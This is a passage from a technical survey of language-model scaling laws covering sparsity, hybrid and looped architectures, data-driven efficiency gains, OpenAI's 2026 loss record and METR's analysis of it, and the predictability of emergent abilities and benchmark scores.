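For their best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, with logarithms to base 10. Doubling the number of experts therefore cut the loss by 2.5% in a model with 100 million active parameters and by 1.9% in one with 1 billion, and the benefit would vanish at 937 billion.

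But every model in the study trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. With 512 experts and one active per token, an expert processed about 250 million tokens on average, however large it was. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ludziejewski and colleagues later varied the length of training and the size of the experts, and found that mixture-of-experts models could beat dense ones at any compute budget.

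Abnar and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law with two terms for sparsity:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/[(1 − S)^δ N^γ]

With their fitted constants, this is approximately

L = 0.94 + 16,613/N^0.60 + 5,456/D^0.40 + 0.46 (1 − S)^0.17 + 17.3/Nₐ^0.16

The last term simplifies because the fitted values of δ and γ are almost equal, and (1 − S)N is roughly the number of active parameters. The table applies the law to models with 1 billion active parameters and 20 billion training tokens, so each takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

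| Sparsity | Total parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dense) | 1 billion | 2.57 |
| 50% | 2 billion | 2.49 |
| 75% | 4 billion | 2.43 |
| 90% | 10 billion | 2.37 |
| 95% | 20 billion | 2.33 |

By the same law, a dense model would need 2 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or four times the compute, to match the model with 90% sparsity. The law is less reliable for very sparse models. It explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs used to fit it, but only 68% among held-out runs at 98% sparsity.

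Total parameters also mattered in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), where they alone explained 93% of the variation in performance between models, compared with 64% for active parameters alone.

#### The best degree of sparsity

Abnar and colleagues found that when compute was the only constraint, the highest sparsity tested worked best at every budget from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. The best sparsity can be lower when total parameters are also limited, for instance by memory. Models with up to about 500 million total parameters did best as dense models at most budgets, and the best sparsity rose with total size. For a given total size, a larger training budget generally lowered the best sparsity.

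Hardware also limits how sparse a model should be. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fitted a similar law at Amazon to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. With a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best sparsity was again the highest in the range, 98.5%. But very sparse models use chips inefficiently, because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts and each expert then processes only a small batch. On four servers running for five days, no model sparser than 96% could complete the training that the FLOP-based optimum required. The best choice for those servers was a less sparse model, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than at 98.5%.

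The two laws have the same sparsity term, but with opposite signs. In Abnar and colleagues' fit, sparsity lowers the loss that a model would reach with unlimited size and data, while in Sarkar and colleagues' fit it raises that loss. Sarkar and colleagues warn that, for most of the constants, their data determine only combinations and not individual values. Both fits are useful for comparing models within the tested range, but not for predicting the loss at unlimited size and data.

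#### The saving in compute

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the saving directly. At Ant Group they trained over 300 models and calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each mixture-of-experts design over a dense one. The gain rose as the active share of experts fell. It also depended on the size of the experts: many small ones beat a few large ones up to a point, and the best had about a sixth of the model's width. For experts of that size, the fitted law reduces to

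gain = (A + 0.016)^−(0.0761 log₁₀ C − 1.025)

where A is the active share of experts. It gives these values:

| Active share of experts | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11 | 20 |

The experiments behind the law stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the last two columns are extrapolations. Tian and colleagues checked one of them by training a model with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones on 1 trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, and it used less than a seventh of the compute.

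In this law, the advantage of a model with 3.1% of its experts active over a dense model grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, which implies an exponent about a tenth larger. Others treat the benefit as a constant factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes a factor of 2 from earlier literature, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out theoretical conditions under which extra experts change mainly the constant rather than the exponent. Tian and colleagues' measurements are better evidence than a single borrowed factor, since they cover two orders of magnitude of compute and retune the main training settings for each budget. But they come from one laboratory's recipe, and the values at 10²⁴ FLOP deserve little confidence.

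### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models such as Mamba, and related recurrent layers, use a fixed-size memory as the LSTM did, but chips can train them in parallel. Their compute grows in proportion to input length, whereas the compute for full attention grows with the square of input length. Hybrid models mix these layers with attention.

The best large comparison is the Allen Institute's *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). It replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the Olmo 3 7B design with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the training recipe nearly the same. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5, and matched its score on the MMLU exam questions with 49% fewer.

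In smaller controlled runs, Merrill and colleagues could not distinguish the hybrid's exponents from the transformer's, but the constant in the hybrid's data term was lower. If the exponents are equal, a hybrid would need less training text than a transformer of the same size, by the same proportion at any loss. The hybrid's advantage is therefore probably a constant factor, like that of the frugal architecture above, and much smaller than the gains from mixture-of-experts at large budgets.

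### Models that reuse layers

A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times. It does more computation with each parameter, the reverse of a mixture-of-experts model. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what the repetition is worth. They trained 116 models that all performed 20 layers of computation per token. Some had 20 distinct layers, and others passed through a shorter shared block two, four or eight times. The fitted law was

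L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^α + B/D^β

Here N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and r is the number of passes through that block. A φ of 1 would mean that a second pass is as good as a second, distinct block, and a φ of 0 would mean that repetition adds nothing. The measured value was 0.46, so four passes make the shared block equivalent to one about 1.9 times its size (4^0.46). In one example, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like a plain model with 580 million but took as much compute to train as a plain model with 1 billion.

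At every compute budget tested, the models with four passes had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than plain models trained with the same compute. The gap was 0.061 for a pair of models trained with about 20 times the largest of those budgets. Because each further reduction in loss takes more compute, a steady gap in loss means that the four-pass models need more and more extra compute to match the plain ones. Better connections between the passes raised φ to 0.65, so the penalty depends partly on the design.

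Looping, which runs the same layers several times, looks better where memory is scarcer than compute. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes designs that add passes to a fixed set of layers and reach a lower loss, but concludes that this benefit need not carry over when shared layers replace distinct ones. Combining loops with experts doesn't clearly solve this problem. In one comparison in the survey, with compute and parameters closely matched, mixture-of-experts models without loops had the lower test loss.

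### Judging an architecture from small runs

Small experiments detect a constant factor well but a difference in slope poorly. In the worked example, after one tenfold increase in compute, the steep curve is only 0.02 lower than it would be with the standard slope, a difference that a badly chosen learning rate can hide. Mistakes that affect only small models are worse because they tilt the whole fitted line, as the long warm-up did in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

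Testing at several sizes is necessary, and Clark and colleagues insisted on it for new routing methods. Their forecast was still wrong because they held the number of training tokens fixed, whereas developers increase it along with model size. The most convincing small-scale studies, including those by Schwethelm and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, fit a law over a range of budgets, retune the settings at each, and then test the law on a larger run. Even this method would miss an architecture that is better only at sizes larger than researchers can afford to test.

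Scale-dependent gains also make it harder to estimate how fast algorithms improve. A developer who adopts the steep architecture gains a factor of 1.3 at 10²² FLOP and a factor of 3.3 once their budget reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, with no new invention in between. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that such growth can look like a steady stream of new algorithms. The estimates depend just as much on the choice of baseline. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the measured advantage of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when they are compared with dense transformers.

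Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests correcting estimates of algorithmic progress by measuring the gain at constant compute, and illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that this year's algorithms, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, match last year's trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The gain appears to be a factor of 3.3. But if this year's algorithms, trained with last year's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, match last year's trained with only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. The lower figure is the right one for forecasting progress if compute stops growing.

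### Equal loss, different abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, so two architectures can reach the same loss with different strengths. The best-documented example is recall from long inputs. A recurrent layer compresses its whole input into a fixed-size memory, while a full-attention layer keeps a record of every token. In Olmo 3's configuration, one Gated DeltaNet layer's memory takes about 1 megabyte, while a full-attention layer needs 128 megabytes for a 32,000-token input.

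*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with different mixtures of linear and full attention layers. Language-modelling loss hardly changed with the mixture, but recall improved markedly as the share of full attention rose. A developer who looked only at the loss would therefore miss the benefit of keeping full attention layers.

Hybrids with enough attention can do well on long inputs. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 with inputs of 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, when both used the same method for handling longer text. With 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, at 95.8 to the hybrid's 92.8. But the attention layers that the hybrid replaced covered only 4,096 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about transformers with full attention in every layer.

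Sparsity and looping change a model's relative strengths in opposite ways. Abnar and colleagues found that, at a given loss, sparser models scored the same on knowledge and language understanding but worse on reading comprehension. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models did worse on knowledge than plain models of equal compute, but as well or better on reasoning. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) also reports that looped designs can match or surpass strong conventional models on complex reasoning.

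A plausible explanation is that knowledge depends mostly on total parameters, while reasoning depends more on the computation done for each token. The evidence comes mainly from small models, and a model may be able to make up for doing less computation per token by writing out more of its reasoning. When Abnar and colleagues had models write longer solutions to school-level mathematics problems, the one mixture-of-experts model they tested gained more accuracy per extra word than they would expect from a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

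## How better data and methods lower loss at the same compute

Besides the architecture, a training recipe includes the text, the way developers filter and mix it, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters to reduce prediction errors, and the learning-rate schedule. A better choice in any of these can lower the loss without increasing training compute.

### Reading a gain off the curve

To describe such gains, multiply the training compute C by an efficiency factor G:

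L = E + K/(G × C)^γ

G is the recipe's compute-equivalent gain over a reference recipe, so a recipe with a G of 10 reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. Multiplying G by training compute, C, gives what researchers call effective compute. For scale-dependent improvements, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers, G grows with C.

A forecast based only on compute keeps G fixed at 1. With the Chinchilla replication's constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. If G rises to 49 while a developer's compute stays constant, the reducible loss halves, but the forecast shows no change. If compute also rises 49-fold, the reducible loss falls to a quarter, but the forecast shows only a halving.

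Researchers read G off a curve fitted to one recipe's losses at several compute budgets. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, compares a recipe trained with about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP with other developers' base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. On private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a loss of 0.202 bits per byte after 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Magic's recipe reached the same loss with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The ratio of the two budgets is 61, while the fitted curve, which smooths out the noise of single runs, gives 48.

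Magic used bits per byte because developers cut text into tokens differently. A program called a tokenizer does the cutting, and a longer token is harder to predict than a short one. Bits per byte spreads the total loss over the length of the text instead:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

A loss of 1.0 nats per token, with tokens averaging four bytes, is 0.36 bits per byte. A model that predicted the same text equally well with tokens averaging five bytes would have a loss of 1.25 nats per token, but still 0.36 bits per byte.

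Estimates of G are sensitive to small errors in the loss, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Magic's next tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss on code only from 0.202 to 0.194. An error of 0.004, or 2% of the loss, would therefore change the estimated gain by a factor of about three.

The gain also depends on the test text. Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Among the research papers, it ranged from 21-fold in mathematics to 120-fold in computer science. Developers choose their data mix for certain uses, so a recipe has a different G for each kind of text.

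Some of Magic's gain may come from how DeepSeek split its compute between model size and training text, rather than from better data or methods. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 675 for each active parameter. By the replication's law, a dense model of that size trained on that much text would take roughly three times the compute that the best split would need to reach the same loss. Magic doesn't give the sizes of its own models or how much text it trained them on. If they are closer to the best split, the comparison treats the extra compute DeepSeek used to make its model cheaper to run as inefficiency.

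### Data sets and model recipes compared

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the contribution of data from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it uses one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and other settings) and one public text collection. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The first collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Recent ones such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

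Patel and Han then trained combinations of recipes and collections, such as an old recipe on new text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't rank the results by loss on a fixed text, since the models had learned from different kinds of text. Instead, they used OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce noise.

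At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of progress in data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, or about 1.5 a year. Progress in model recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7, or about 1.2 a year. The two kinds of progress hardly depended on each other. Adding one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores. If the gains multiply, using the 2025 data and recipe instead of the 2019 ones is equivalent to about 44 times the compute, and data accounts for about two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

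Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. They argue that better model recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and runs become too slow to be practical. Better normalisation, mixture-of-experts layers and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) are among the changes that let models and clusters grow further before hitting these problems. A training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little of this benefit, because the 2019 recipe still works at that scale.

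They also expect careful filtering to matter less at scale. Poor text uses up capacity that a small model needs for good text, but a large model has capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to make dozens of passes over it, which works worse than one pass over a larger, less filtered collection. Overtraining makes this shortage worse, and Patel and Han put some frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.

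The experiment, however, misses much of what larger text collections are worth to a large model, which biases its result in the other direction. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. Using Chinchilla's training compute would require about 150 passes over it. The experiment therefore mostly compares the quality of the collections. The choice of benchmarks may also have favored the newer data, since a classifier trained to find text that raises benchmark scores will tend to select text that helps on a benchmark. The factor of 12.0 is good evidence that data matters a lot in small models, but it is a poor guide to how the gains divide at 10²⁵ FLOP.

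If data does drive progress at scale, progress could stall when developers run out of useful text. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can make up for the shortage. Progress could also speed up. They relay a point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of the past improvement in data came from trying out datasets and measuring the results, which automated researchers could also do.

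### OpenAI's record of loss

Evidence from much larger models became public in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. As a first step, he published the company's own record, which covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's internal code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists some of the values, and the table's last column adds the typical probability that each implies for the correct next token.

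| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Current models in late 2026 | below 0.8 | 45% or more |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% |

Progress was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

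METR fitted two straight segments to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model. Other fits give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the early slope is close to zero. With a later slope of 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of four and one of 0.016 gives ten.

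Under a power law, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by less each year. The speed-up therefore means that effective compute must have started to grow much faster, but how fast depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code sample, which nobody knows. The next table gives rough estimates, starting from a loss of 0.90 and using the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla replication, though the right exponent for OpenAI's models and code may differ.

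| Assumed irreducible loss | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 16 times |

In each row the number of doublings a year rises about eightfold, so the speed-up doesn't depend much on the assumed floor, but the estimated pace since February 2026 depends on it heavily.

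The growth in the middle column is also surprisingly low. Even at the highest assumed floor, OpenAI's effective compute grew by only about 40% a year before 2026, while public data and recipes alone improved by about 90% a year in Patel and Han's small runs. OpenAI may have used its efficiency gains to make models cheaper at a similar loss, or put its compute into post-training. The code sample may also have missed progress that other text would have shown.

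The record plots loss against date rather than training compute, so no one outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better data and methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as proof that pretraining still improves models, but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### What might explain the break

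In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed progress arrived at once, which would explain METR's break without any change in the underlying pace of research. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and METR's break falls at almost the same time. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed about five or six months after Spud. That leaves time for another very large training run using computing capacity built up in the meantime, since outsiders usually estimate that such a run takes three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

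If the improvements were only delayed, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of research than either segment. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's early slope, but only about a quarter of the later one. If this explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

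A change of tokenizer could also distort the record. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens. This would raise the loss per token even if the model predicted the text equally well. An uncorrected switch would hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the early segment too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

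Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges how little held-out text it used. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, since all 13 were tested on the same easy and hard passages. It seems a greater worry that the sample is all code from one company, because a developer that adds more code to its training mix will improve more at predicting code than elsewhere. Raschka mentions the share of code in the mix as one possible source of further pretraining gains.

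On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling study, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it, since it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, METR added the curve to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that the difference comes partly from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

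Part of the break fits gw's account, because the company whose loss had stalled then had the sharper drop. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster.

The two curves can be compared only by their shapes, meaning when each one was flat and when it bent. The companies test on different texts, and each text has its own irreducible loss, so a lower loss at one company doesn't mean that its models predict text better. The slopes can't be compared either, because the same improvement in a model can lower the loss by different amounts on different texts.

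### Why the capability indices show no break

Neither Epoch AI's ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar combined score, shows a change of trend in early 2026. METR describes the MCI in the appendix to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Techkoll explains that METR had reason to expect a change, because a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

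The ECI usually rises by 14 points a year, or about 10 points in nine months. If its rise had sped up as much as the decline in OpenAI's loss, it would have gained about 75 points in that time. A single model's score is uncertain by only a few points, so even a much weaker link between loss and the index should have been visible.

The indices had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows models only five attempts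 and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December 2026, in a research note that it says was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, the explanation is that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures only prediction, because the model is tested on one token at a time and has no room to work anything out. Models can write at length when tested for the ECI and MCI, so those scores reflect both abilities. If so, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens at some times and mainly in prediction at others.

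An index could stay on trend this way. Suppose, using invented figures, that before February 2026 lower loss added 2 points a year and better use of tokens added 12. If lower loss then added 9 points and better use of tokens only 5, the index would still rise by 14 points a year. The weak point of this explanation is that gains from one source must have slowed just as gains from the other sped up. Scoring the same models with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens would test the explanation directly. If METR is right, those scores should show a break in 2026.

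Other evidence confirms that capability indices can rise without any fall in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) measures the effect across open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal base-model loss, the ECI rose 52% as fast over time as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether loss was measured on code, web text or mixed pretraining data.

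Ivanov's estimate explains why the ECI could keep rising while OpenAI's loss was flat. It explains 2026 less well, because if about half of the index's usual rise depended on loss, a sevenfold change in the pace of that half would still be noticeable. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the loss figures are OpenAI's, while the ECI trend follows the highest score from any developer. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), split the trend by company and found that only OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024. Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled, once. Anthropic has since caught up and now sets most of the top scores, so a change in OpenAI's rate of progress in 2026 might be hard to see in the index. Comparing OpenAI's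 loss with the scores of its own models would avoid this problem.

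## How different capabilities rise as loss falls

The same fall in loss may noticeably improve a model's recall of facts while leaving its arithmetic unchanged. To forecast a benchmark score, researchers either add a second relationship, from loss to the score, or fit the score directly to compute.

### Two routes from compute to a score

The two-stage route starts with a law for loss, often the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. An S-curve then converts that loss, L, into a score:

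score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from there to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k is the steepness. Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores roughly this way. The second stage magnifies errors from the first. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.05 and, on the steep part of the S-curve, raises accuracy by 25 points. A loss forecast that is off by 0.01, or about half a percent, then puts the accuracy forecast off by 5 points.

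Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried the direct route at Apple. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy Q:

−ln Q = A/C^α

This law gives an S-curve when accuracy is plotted against compute C on a logarithmic axis. If α were 0.3, for example, a model that scores 10% would reach 32%, 56%, 75% and 86% after four successive tenfold increases in compute. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

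They fitted the law to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K's word problems. The direct law had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage route. However, the direct law's relative errors on the individual benchmarks average 4.7%, so its lead may be smaller. A more flexible curve with a bend in it fitted the smaller runs better than the direct law but predicted the larger ones slightly worse.

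The direct law cannot show when a model will begin to improve at a task, because the fit uses only runs that already score at least 5 points above chance. It also holds only for a given mix of training text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on plain web text instead, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The extrapolation is also short, covering less than a tenfold increase in compute, compared with 300-fold for Marin's forecast of loss.

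### Sudden jumps in ability

Some abilities seem to appear from nowhere as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Model |
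|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Gaining from written-out reasoning on mathematics word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

The thresholds are coarse because GPT-3's two largest versions differ 13-fold in compute, so an ability that first shows up in the larger one could have emerged at any level of compute between them. The last row shows that failure at every tested size doesn't rule out success with more scaling. GPT-3 failed that test at every size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, which has the same basic design, passed after more scaling.

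#### The case that the measure makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If a task gives credit only when all n tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

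accuracy = e^(−n × loss)

The table halves the loss at each step.

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average wrong tokens in five | Five-token answers fully right | Twenty-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% | 37% |

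The number of wrong tokens falls gradually from the first row, while the score on twenty-token answers stays near zero for three rows and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the first two scores in the last column would almost certainly both be zero. The formula also gives −ln(accuracy) = n × loss. If the loss on the answers falls as a power of compute, with no irreducible part, this is exactly the direct law that Apple's researchers fitted but did not explain.

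Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two scoring rules, which required either an exact match with the target text or the choice of the correct option. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

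#### What the argument leaves open

Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, and they found that loss on six emergent tasks improved even while accuracy was still at chance. But they could not tell from the falling loss where accuracy would rise sharply. The jump in usefulness is also real for people who need correct sums, because they have little use for a model that gets only most of the digits right. The 2023 result is strong evidence that many jumps have gradual causes that researchers could detect in small models, but much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast the jumps.

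Some sudden jumps in capability remain even when the metric changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden jump where the runs went from failing to succeeding, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on chance.

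The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss. They found the same pattern in a 0.5-billion-parameter language model after resetting its final attention layer and output layer and training it again with 80 different random seeds. When a tenth of the new training text came from the MMLU exam questions, some runs scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, and others scored 25% or more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format in every run. Nobody has repeated this with full pretraining runs of large models because it would cost far too much. We therefore don't know how much luck affects the capabilities of frontier models.

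Some tasks also require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. In the addition experiments, no single-layer model learned the general method, however wide it was. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. The minimum is a limited guide for forecasting, since in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

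### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A smooth measure can still be an unpredictable one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual multiple-choice questions through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark:

1. The model gives the correct answer some probability, out of everything it could write next.
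2. The scorer divides that by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. The model gets the mark if the correct option has the highest share.

Step 2 takes the wrong answers into account. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of one tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The larger model has learned something about the question, perhaps which kinds of answer are plausible, but now gets it wrong.

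The researchers measured how closely each question's result followed training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After step 2, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and after step 3 even fewer did. Using the Brier score, the continuous measure that removed emergent jumps in the 2023 study, did not restore the correlation, because the score also depends on the wrong answers. A better forecast would need a scaling law for the tempting wrong answers as well as for the right one.

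### How often the forecasts fail

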